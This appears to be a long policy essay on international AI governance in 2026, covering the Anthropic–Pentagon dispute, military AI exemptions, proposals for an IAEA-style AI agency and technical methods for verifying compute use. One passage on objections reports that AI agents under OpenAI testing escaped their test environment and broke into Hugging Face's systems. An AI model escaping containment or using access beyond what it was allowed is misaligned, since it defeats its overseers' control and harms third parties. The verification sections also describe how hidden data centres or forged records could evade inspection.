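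Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. That designation is meant to keep out suppliers through which an adversary might spy on or sabotage military systems, and the government had not publicly applied it to an American company before.

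OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours. The published terms, which cite Directive 3000.09, bar OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so this limit is only as strict as the Pentagon's own policy. Anthropic had asked for a limit that the Pentagon could not change by itself.

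The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found the designation under one law unconstitutional because the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

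The two rulings favor opposite sides but do not conflict in law, because the Californian court examined why the government had punished the company, while the appeals court examined whether a different statute allowed officials to treat the company as a risk. Neither court decided whether an army may use a language model in an autonomous weapon.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders, Congress and the courts set the limits on military force, and that a private company should not add its own. Officials said they had no interest in unlawful surveillance or in removing people from decisions to kill, but would not promise a supplier to avoid either. They also feared that a company might restrict its product during an operation. A missile manufacturer has no say over its customer's targets, and an army could hardly function if every supplier had a veto.

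Anthropic's case rests partly on a technical argument by Amodei that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The company that builds a model has good evidence about how it fails. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of almost anyone's life. Anthropic also denied in court that it could switch off or alter Claude once the model was running on the military's classified systems.

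Each side's objection to the other is sound. A company answers to its owners and customers, so the public has no reason to treat its usage policy as a substitute for law. But "all lawful purposes" is a weak assurance when governments have declined to write specific laws. Contract limits also lose their effect if another supplier will do the work without them, as Google found when other companies took over its work on Maven. A rule that applied to every supplier and every army would remove that competitive pressure, but the United States opposed such a rule in Geneva.

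### Military exemptions in AI law

General AI laws do not fill the gap, because their drafters left armed forces out.

| Instrument | What it leaves out | What it still covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them | A system built for an army but later used for a civilian purpose |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | National defence entirely; members need not apply it to activities that protect national security | Other public uses of AI, with a duty to respect international law in the exempt security activities |
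| UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI (2025) | The military domain | Civilian risks, benefits and governance |

European governments have kept control of defence for themselves, and many states would have refused to join a UN panel that studied their weapons. The military exemptions made agreement possible. But they depend on how AI is used, and a general-purpose model can have both civilian and military uses. A company that sells a model to hospitals must meet the EU's rules for that product, but the AI Act does not govern an army that adapts the same model to choose targets, even if that use is far more dangerous.

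The exemptions also leave civilian regulators without information about military AI. An accident with a medical model may lead to a report that other developers can learn from, but a similar failure in a targeting system will usually remain secret, even if both systems were built on the same model.

### Checking human control

The Geneva draft calls for states to run their own legal reviews, tests and training, and to investigate possible violations through "effective internal mechanisms". It does not create an inspectorate. An international agency would have to check that work from outside, and it could not do so by counting weapons the way the IAEA counts uranium, because an update taking only minutes could make a hundred human-controlled drones autonomous.

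The agency would instead have to verify how armies use AI. It could start by comparing a state's declared policy with its training manuals, legal reviews and logs. These records would show some signs of poor control without revealing any target. If one operator approved 180 attacks in an hour, an average of 20 seconds each, the agency could ask what the operator had been able to check in that time.

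Inspectors could also attend tests. They might verify that an operator can cancel an attack, that the weapon stops at the edge of its permitted area, and that it does not attack after losing its link. Tests need large numbers to prove much. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling police search logs. To have 95 per cent confidence that a weapon fails in less than a share p of trials, inspectors need roughly

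n = 3 / p

trials without a failure. For a rate of one in a thousand, that means about 3,000 flawless trials. The result holds only for the conditions and the software version in the test, so a significant update would require new ones. Simulations could supply many of the trials cheaply, if inspectors trusted the simulator.

The agency's third task would be to investigate incidents. Witnesses, wreckage and satellite images can show that an attack struck a market, but only the attacker's records can show who chose the target. The agency would need the right to request those records and a way to check that nobody had altered them. The IAEA's rule for submarine fuel, paragraph 14 of its model agreement, is a partial precedent for reporting on a military activity without revealing its details.

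### A record of every attack

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The paper proposed that armed forces record each attack by a remotely operated weapon, including what the operator saw and did, and which operator and commander were accountable. The armed forces would keep the recording but register a digital fingerprint of it with the treaty's organisation.

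The fingerprint reveals nothing about the attack. If a serious allegation arose later, the organisation could ask for the recording and calculate the fingerprint again. A match would show that nobody had altered the file since registration. A government that refused to produce the file, or produced one that did not match, would have to explain why.

The obvious objection is secrecy, because even without the recordings, a stream of fingerprints would show an outsider how many attacks an army had made and when. Cryptography can hide most of that. The army could combine the day's fingerprints in pairs, calculate a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeat the process until one remained, then register only that one. To prove later that a particular recording was among 1,024, it would disclose that recording and ten other fingerprints, one for each round of pairing, without revealing the other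 1,023 recordings. The army could also add blank entries to disguise the total number of recordings.

An inquiry would still require someone to view the recording, which might reveal a camera's quality, a unit's position or the source of a tip. A small panel could watch it on the state's premises with sensitive parts obscured, but governments at war might refuse even that. The organisation could then report the refusal, but a state facing an invasion may care little about the report.

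Software creates a harder problem, because a state could show inspectors a drone that needs an operator and later install software that lets it attack without one. Gubrud and Altmann's method partly avoids this by checking each attack instead of the design. An autonomous attack would leave no genuine record of an operator's decision, but the state could fabricate one, and AI has made convincing video far easier to produce than it was in 2013. A short deadline for registering each record's fingerprint would leave less time for forgery, but a state could still record an operator pressing a button that was not connected to the weapon.

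Drones that destroy themselves on impact also destroy any records on board. The control station can record the data it receives, but armies want autonomy largely for when jamming cuts off that data. For those attacks, the most useful evidence would be the order given before launch, which would state the permitted targets, the area, the time limit and the name of the commander who approved them. Investigators could compare that order with where the weapon struck, but they could not learn from it why the software chose that target.

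## 2023 to 2026: proposals for an international AI agency

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short post on governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build it. This authority would cover only projects above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models.

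The post did not explain which countries would join, what they would gain, or what would happen to one that refused. The IAEA's founders had needed years of bargaining to settle such questions.

### Four ways to build it

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, among the early supporters of the idea, but notes that critics attacked it before anyone had worked out a detailed plan. Of the proposals, his follows the nuclear system most closely. His International AI Agency would have the IAEA's dual mandate, spreading the benefits of frontier models and checking that nobody developed them unsafely. It would write safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help members acquire skills and computing power.

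Belfield expects this agency to grow out of the network of AI safety institutes that ten countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. The institutes would first compare their tests of new models and agree on common methods. They would then check whether companies had published what they promised. Inspectors would enter data centres only in the last stage. He considers that stage a long-term goal, since the IAEA took until the early 1970s to agree on its main model for inspections.

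Belfield would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the export rule in Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A country that lost this status could regain it. Ordinary electronics would be unaffected, because only about 1 in 400,000 chips is of this advanced type.

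Robert Trager, a political scientist, and his colleagues proposed a less intrusive body in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would regulate its own AI developers, and the organization would audit whether the country's laws and regulators met a common standard. Other governments would enforce the standard by refusing to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to export chips to them. The proposal does not cover military AI.

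Civil aviation works in much the same way. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets standards and audits how well each country supervises its airlines. The United States also assesses countries against those standards itself. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States for more than two years, which gave their government a strong reason to improve. Certification needs few inspectors and keeps company secrets within the country. But an auditor who reads a country's laws and interviews its regulators may learn little about what happens inside a data centre, especially if the government wants to protect its leading company.

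"Chips for Peace" (2024), a proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, is named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. It calls for the United States and its allies to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use joint export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

| | Who joins | What members gain | What the body or its members check | Who enforces |
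|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post | Not specified | Not specified | Projects above a threshold of capability or compute | The international authority |
| Belfield | Probably US allies, without China | Advanced chips, skills and computing power | Companies and data centres | Members that export chips |
| Trager and colleagues | Any state willing to regulate civilian AI | Trade with other members, including in chips | National laws and regulators | Other governments, through trade restrictions |
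| O'Keefe | The United States and its allies first | A share in the benefits of frontier AI | Each member's regulation of frontier AI | Members, through joint export controls |

Another group of proposals would take the most advanced work away from competing companies. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, suggested an "island", a secure international laboratory that would be the only place to do research on superintelligence. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that governments would then have to detect unauthorised projects elsewhere. Any such project would be illegal whatever its purpose, just as any national uranium mine would have been under the American plan of 1946.

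### How much leverage chips provide

Belfield's plan relies on the small number of firms that make advanced chips. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Those firms are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of governments could run the agreement. A registry of chips could start with reports from six companies.

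Belfield also argues that countries cannot easily stockpile chips, because each generation soon becomes outdated. His figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly a cut-off would hurt. He thought that training runs could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 2030. Spread evenly over seven years, that is growth of

10,000^(1/7) ≈ 3.7 times a year.

If a country had as much compute as the leaders when its chip supply stopped, and kept the same stock of chips, it would have about 27 per cent of the leaders' compute after one year and 7 per cent after two.

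A cut-off would be a severe penalty, but it would take effect slowly. A frontier training run takes months, so a government could break the rules and finish its model before the shortage did much harm. It would then keep the model, because nobody can take back a set of weights. A cut-off would be better at deterring governments that care about their position several years ahead than at stopping a project already under way.

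Having few suppliers also means that one of them can undo the policy. The United States relaxed its chip controls on China in January 2026 without asking China to accept any safety inspection. Belfield had rejected the charge that his agreement would antagonise China, arguing that existing controls cut China off completely and his plan would give it a way to regain access. Since January, China has been able to obtain some of those chips without the agreement.

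### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that governments agree enough about the danger. Wasil notes that the bombing of Japan had made the risk of atomic weapons obvious before the IAEA was founded, but that experts still dispute whether, when and how advanced AI might threaten global security. Belfield replies that systematic testing would supply the missing evidence.

By 2026, it was harder than in 2023 to argue that the danger from AI was only speculation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions over five days (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). That September, 128 of the 194 speakers in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five delegations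 four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The speakers who mentioned AI did not necessarily agree to inspections, and the American government's conclusions were very different from those of other governments.

A second objection came from Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, who argued in 2023 that software is too hard to detect for the IAEA model to fit. Belfield accepts this for finished models but not for training, because training frontier models requires very large data centres. He expected a single data centre to need 5 gigawatts by 2030, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. He concedes that his plans would be much less compelling if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute required or if developers could spread training across many sites.

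Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, made a broader version of this objection in October 2026. He told the Russian news site Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because verification was "practically impossible". He said that leading work may be secret, that the technology has many users and spreads quickly, and that developers can build it into many other systems. He also cited the Pentagon's position as a major factor. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could enforce a comprehensive ban, the proposal he was discussing. They are weaker objections to an agency that monitors only the largest training runs, which Belfield thinks would involve five to ten companies.

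Most of those companies are private, and much of their value lies in secrets that an inspector might see. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The chemical industry is a more hopeful precedent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects private plants, and the main American industry association supported the treaty that created it. But OPCW inspectors look for particular chemicals and can often ignore how a company makes its products, while an AI inspector who tests a model may need access to the product itself.

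An agency might also preserve the leading countries' advantage. Belfield admits that his chip agreement could attract the same complaint as the NPT, that it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. He expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips, to resent it. The agreement would be more open than the NPT, because a country could qualify by regulating its developers, whereas no country can now become a recognised nuclear-weapon state. The rules would still bind buyers more tightly than sellers, since the agency could withhold chips from Saudi Arabia but could hardly withhold American designs from the United States.

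Finally, critics point to the IAEA's weak enforcement powers. Wasil's examples include Iran and chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 after finding that it had violated the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and no official OPCW investigation of the Russian forces followed. The treaty allows members to demand an inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, but none did so in its first 25 years.

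Wasil concludes that such agencies provide valuable information but cannot replace the will of powerful governments. Belfield's chip agreement would partly bypass the Security Council, because exporters could stop deliveries without a vote there. But they could also exempt an ally, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India.

### The diplomacy of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). By early December 2026 governments had not done so, though they had discussed AI far more than before. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes a UN meeting in Geneva that July as the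 first dedicated to AI governance and open to every member. The UN had also set up a scientific panel, but neither the panel nor the Geneva dialogue has inspectors.

The most direct step towards an agency came on 21 September, when a group of leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders wanted companies to submit models to mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI passed certain capability thresholds.

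By the next day, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. The wording was also cautious. It referred to exploring an institution rather than founding one, and a body that enables verification might only train national evaluators or publish test methods.

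On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace because it makes dual-use expertise on cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for governments to license frontier AI and rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to race.

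The Council meeting was a briefing and gave nobody new powers. The American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was consistent with his government's earlier statements. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, urged countries to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". In September President Trump called international oversight a "globalist scheme", according to the headline of Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

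Trump instead obtained voluntary promises from companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were to follow by the end of January. Outside auditors can find problems that a company would prefer to overlook, but these auditors work for the companies they audit, and the accord gives foreign governments no role.

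France took a different approach at a meeting in Paris on 9 November. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), nine governments and nine companies promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments promised safe channels for employees who report dangers. The signatories included Britain, France and Japan, which had been absent from the September call. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but Google and Meta are not on the list of signatories.

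The Dutch text lists "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day earlier, has the same sentence without that word. Both versions leave oversight to national authorities, with help from independent evaluators, so neither creates a right to inspect another country's developers.

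Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block training it judged too risky. He does not support a general pause, but a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. These inspection powers would belong to a government rather than an international agency.

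Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford compulsory testing more easily than new rivals can. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would delay the leading company most. An international agency would face the same charge if the leading companies helped to write its standards.

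On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain had already agreed to work on international AI governance with Norway, one of the leaders of the September call. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but the group decides by consensus and has no inspectorate.

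In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed China's own international body, a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and technical standards and to help developing countries share in the technology. The announcement offered members access and a voice but did not mention inspections. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. That position does not settle whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

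| Initiative | Form | What it provides for checking | International right to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | Permanent UN processes | Scientific reports and discussion | No |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Political statement | Independent testing, and a possible institution to enable verification | No, though one might follow |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises by companies | Auditors hired by the companies | No |
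| Paris Declaration | Voluntary promises by governments and companies | Independent evaluation under national authorities | No |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal for legislation | Evaluators inside companies | No, national powers only |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for 2027 | Independent checks, with details still open | Not specified |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Chinese proposal | Common rules and standards | None announced |

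### What could replace the nuclear bargain

An AI treaty could not simply copy the NPT's exchange of peaceful technology for restraint and inspection. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so they have no such capability to give up. The work that most needs inspection takes place mainly in the United States and China, which depend least on other countries' help and so have the least reason to accept inspection in return for it.

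Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to reactors and fuel, and would appeal most to countries with money and electricity but no chip industry, such as the Gulf states. A country that cannot afford a large data centre would gain more from shared computing power or trained staff, which is why both Belfield and O'Keefe include some sharing of benefits.

Secure access to frontier models might be worth even more. After the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed to parliament that the cut-off applied to all users, and that Dutch and European users had lost access without any European say or right of appeal. Any government whose hospitals or ministries rely on a foreign model has reason to fear that this could happen again.

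To address a similar fear about nuclear fuel, the IAEA has since 2019 kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their normal supply for reasons such as a political dispute. An AI agency could guarantee members the use of certain models, or time on data centres it controlled, and suspend the service only after its board had found a violation. This service would be easier to withdraw than a shipment of chips. But the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to cut off foreign users, and would want something in return.

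The offer also has to be better than what countries can get without inspection. Anyone can download capable open-weight models from Chinese companies, so the only benefit of joining is guaranteed access to a frontier model instead of a somewhat weaker free one. If the gap between them shrinks, countries have less reason to accept inspectors.

Trager and colleagues rely on trade instead. Exclusion from large markets would hurt even a country with its own chips and models, but the threat is credible only if the importing countries are willing to accept their share of the cost. An import ban would also be hard to apply, because many companies now use AI to design products, market them or keep accounts, and customs officers cannot tell which products it contributed to.

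Assurance about rivals may be the only benefit that the United States and China could not get elsewhere. Each might accept limits on a dangerous kind of training if it could confirm that the other was complying. Such an arrangement would be closer to an arms control agreement between two powers than to the NPT, and it would help other countries only indirectly. It would also require both governments to believe that an uncontrolled AI would threaten them more than a slower national programme would. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (September 2026), Gold contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

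### Without the United States or China

Belfield thought the most likely agency was a group of American allies that excluded China. He cited general hostility between the United States and China, China's anger at the chip controls, and Western fear of Chinese spies among the inspectors. Such a group would control most of the chip supply, but it would leave out the second-largest developer, and members would worry that their restraint was helping China catch up. The plan also assumed that the United States would lead, but by 2026 the American government was publicly rejecting the idea while many of its allies were asking for it.

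The history of the NPT gives some reason to think an AI agency could work without every major country. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992, 22 years after it took effect, and by then most of the world had accepted its rules. But the United States and the Soviet Union had written the treaty together and pressed their allies to sign. An AI agency that included neither of the leading AI powers would lack that kind of support.

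The countries that signed the September call have some influence of their own. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The European Union can set conditions for any company that wants to sell a model to its 450 million people. Norway, Canada and the United Arab Emirates have electricity and sites for data centres. Together they could agree on tests, pool reports of incidents, train inspectors and open their data centres to one another.

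They could not inspect the American and Chinese laboratories where most frontier training happens, so they could give their citizens little assurance about the most capable models before release. It would be as if non-nuclear states had set up the IAEA among themselves and inspected one another's research reactors. Threatening to withhold ASML's machines or access to the European market would also invite retaliation from the United States, on which most of these countries rely for defence and chips.

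The incident channel that the two powers agreed on in September 2026 involves no inspections, but it could help lead to an agency because both sides must agree on what counts as a serious incident and name officials to take the other side's calls. Any UN agency would also need an advocate, and Guterres, who has argued for creating one since 2023, is leaving office. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical for AI governance. The Security Council recommends the candidate, and the United States and China can each veto its choice.

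## 2023 to 2026: how inspectors could check AI development

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with compute, because a large training run is much harder to hide than a finished model. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues for targeting compute because outsiders can detect it, governments can deny it to particular buyers, and inspectors can count it.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory those processors need. An agency with inspectors at a few dozen factories could count nearly every new AI chip before it reached a buyer.

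*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would check that declared uses of compute were real and followed the rules, and that nobody was using compute in secret, either at a known data centre or at a hidden one. The IAEA makes a similar division when it checks whether a state's declaration is correct and complete.

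No government has agreed to inspections of its AI development, but researchers have worked out most of the steps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. It assumes that both governments badly want an agreement but that either might still cheat.

### From the chip register to the site visit

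The agency would first need a register of AI chips. Each manufacturer would report the serial number of every chip it made, and each owner would report when it sold, moved or destroyed one. Inspectors could count chips without measurement error, as IAEA inspectors count fuel assemblies at a reactor.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, that put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

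Each government would then declare the location, power supply and number of chips of each of its data centres, and every training run above an agreed size. The agency could compare these declarations with the register, customs data and electricity records. The European Union already applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that this rule relies on figures that companies report themselves, as did an American rule that President Trump revoked in 2025.

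During a site visit, inspectors would count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to show whether any left the building. Scher and Thiergart believe such visits could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in.

Between visits, a chip could help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

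distance = speed of light × reply time / 2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and replies to several servers narrow the area. A cheat can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, because no signal travels faster than light. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another machine could then reply in its place. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

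### Accounting for the work

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training software makes useful work of 40 per cent of that, a run lasting 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips,

which is about 69 million chip-hours.

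Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips do to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. A country with ten data centres of 50,000 chips each has 1.08 billion chip-hours to use in 90 days. The forbidden run would take 6.4 per cent of them, so inspectors would have to confirm what the chips were doing, or that they were idle, for at least 93.6 per cent of those hours. The actual requirement is stricter, because a slower run could use unexplained hours from several 90-day periods.

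Inspectors can confirm a declared training run by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used between copies. An inspector picks an interval at random, starts from the saved weights, runs the same program on the same data, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. If 5 per cent of the intervals were false, 60 random checks would find at least one false interval 95 per cent of the time.

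For a run of 10²⁶ operations divided into 10,000 intervals, those 60 checks would take 6 × 10²³ operations, which a cluster of 1,000 chips could do in about 17 days. Re-running would confirm that the declared work took place, but inspectors would need compute accounting to tell whether there was also time for other work.

The main obstacle is finding somewhere to re-run the calculations. The inspector's cluster would hold the developer's weights and data, so each country would have to be sure that the other could not steal from it or tamper with it. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors would have to allow a margin of error too small to hide a false record.

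### Sites that nobody declares

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they need so much cooling. A 10-megawatt site, which can power about 10,000 H100 chips, typically has rows of cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place beside its small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

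Nobody had tried to conceal the data centres in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately hidden sites with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, though the largest would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect AI data centres on the seabed, or whether they could be large enough to train frontier models.

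Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret buildings. If every new chip is registered, inspectors only have to search for chips sold before the agreement began. Tracking chips becomes more important as developers learn to train one model across many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights using computers on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links.

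People may be the best source on hidden sites. Exiles, for example, revealed Iran's plant at Natanz. A large project needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk, and an agency could offer them protection and a confidential way to report. A government can reduce the risk of leaks by using fewer and more loyal people, which is easier when the project is smaller.

### Six layers of checks

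Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each would provide largely independent evidence, so a government that defeated one layer might still be caught by another.

| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Record the work each chip does | Some features are common, but they are not secure enough against a government, and older chips may need replacing |
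| Taps on the network | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but must still design and test them |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that the declared work accounts for all the activity | Possible on existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations in confidence | Ready to begin, with uncertain results |
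| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Simple and well established, but people may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence without the other state's consent | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they warn that a government could probably evade the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. Some of that research has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would then have one connection to watch instead of thousands of chips. The recordings would still need to be analysed, and the method does not address hidden data centres.

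Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods and found that the ones a treaty would most need are the least developed. Billing records, electricity meters and physical inspections are available now. Software that recognises AI training from a computer's activity has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it. A secure meter inside each chip might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

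Ansari argues that these devices do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with IAEA seals. A government could alter a few chips in a specialised laboratory but could hardly alter thousands. The greater danger is a flaw planted during design or manufacture, because every chip in the series would have it.

Until the verification technology is ready, inspectors can often use closer access instead. Those who live at a data centre and can watch the hardware depend less on verification features built into the chips. The checks that could start soonest are therefore also the most intrusive, and governments may be least willing to accept them.

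*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls on AI chips to test verification methods that a later agreement could use. It rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established, but rates audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers as novel.

### Methods borrowed from nuclear inspection

Some IAEA methods do not depend on radioactivity. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) matches 24 of the agency's tools to possible AI versions, judges how feasible each would be, and discusses three in detail.

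Krawec rates a database of public information highly. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for their assigned countries. An AI version could track model releases, patents and hardware shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

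She rates voluntary reporting as medium. Some states send the IAEA trade data that they are not required to provide. AI companies already publish documents about the abilities and risks of new models, and could add their compute use, safety incidents and outside audits. Reporting may help companies avoid stricter laws, but they can leave out whatever embarrasses them.

Hardware inventories get a low rating. They would work like the itemised lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA, but would cover a data centre's chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec thinks the idea is sound but needs a central body with the power to demand the lists, and no such body exists.

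These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce each tool, not how much it would reveal. A public database scores well because it needs nobody's consent, but without consent it cannot show what happens inside a data centre. The inventory would be the most useful of the three for compute accounting.

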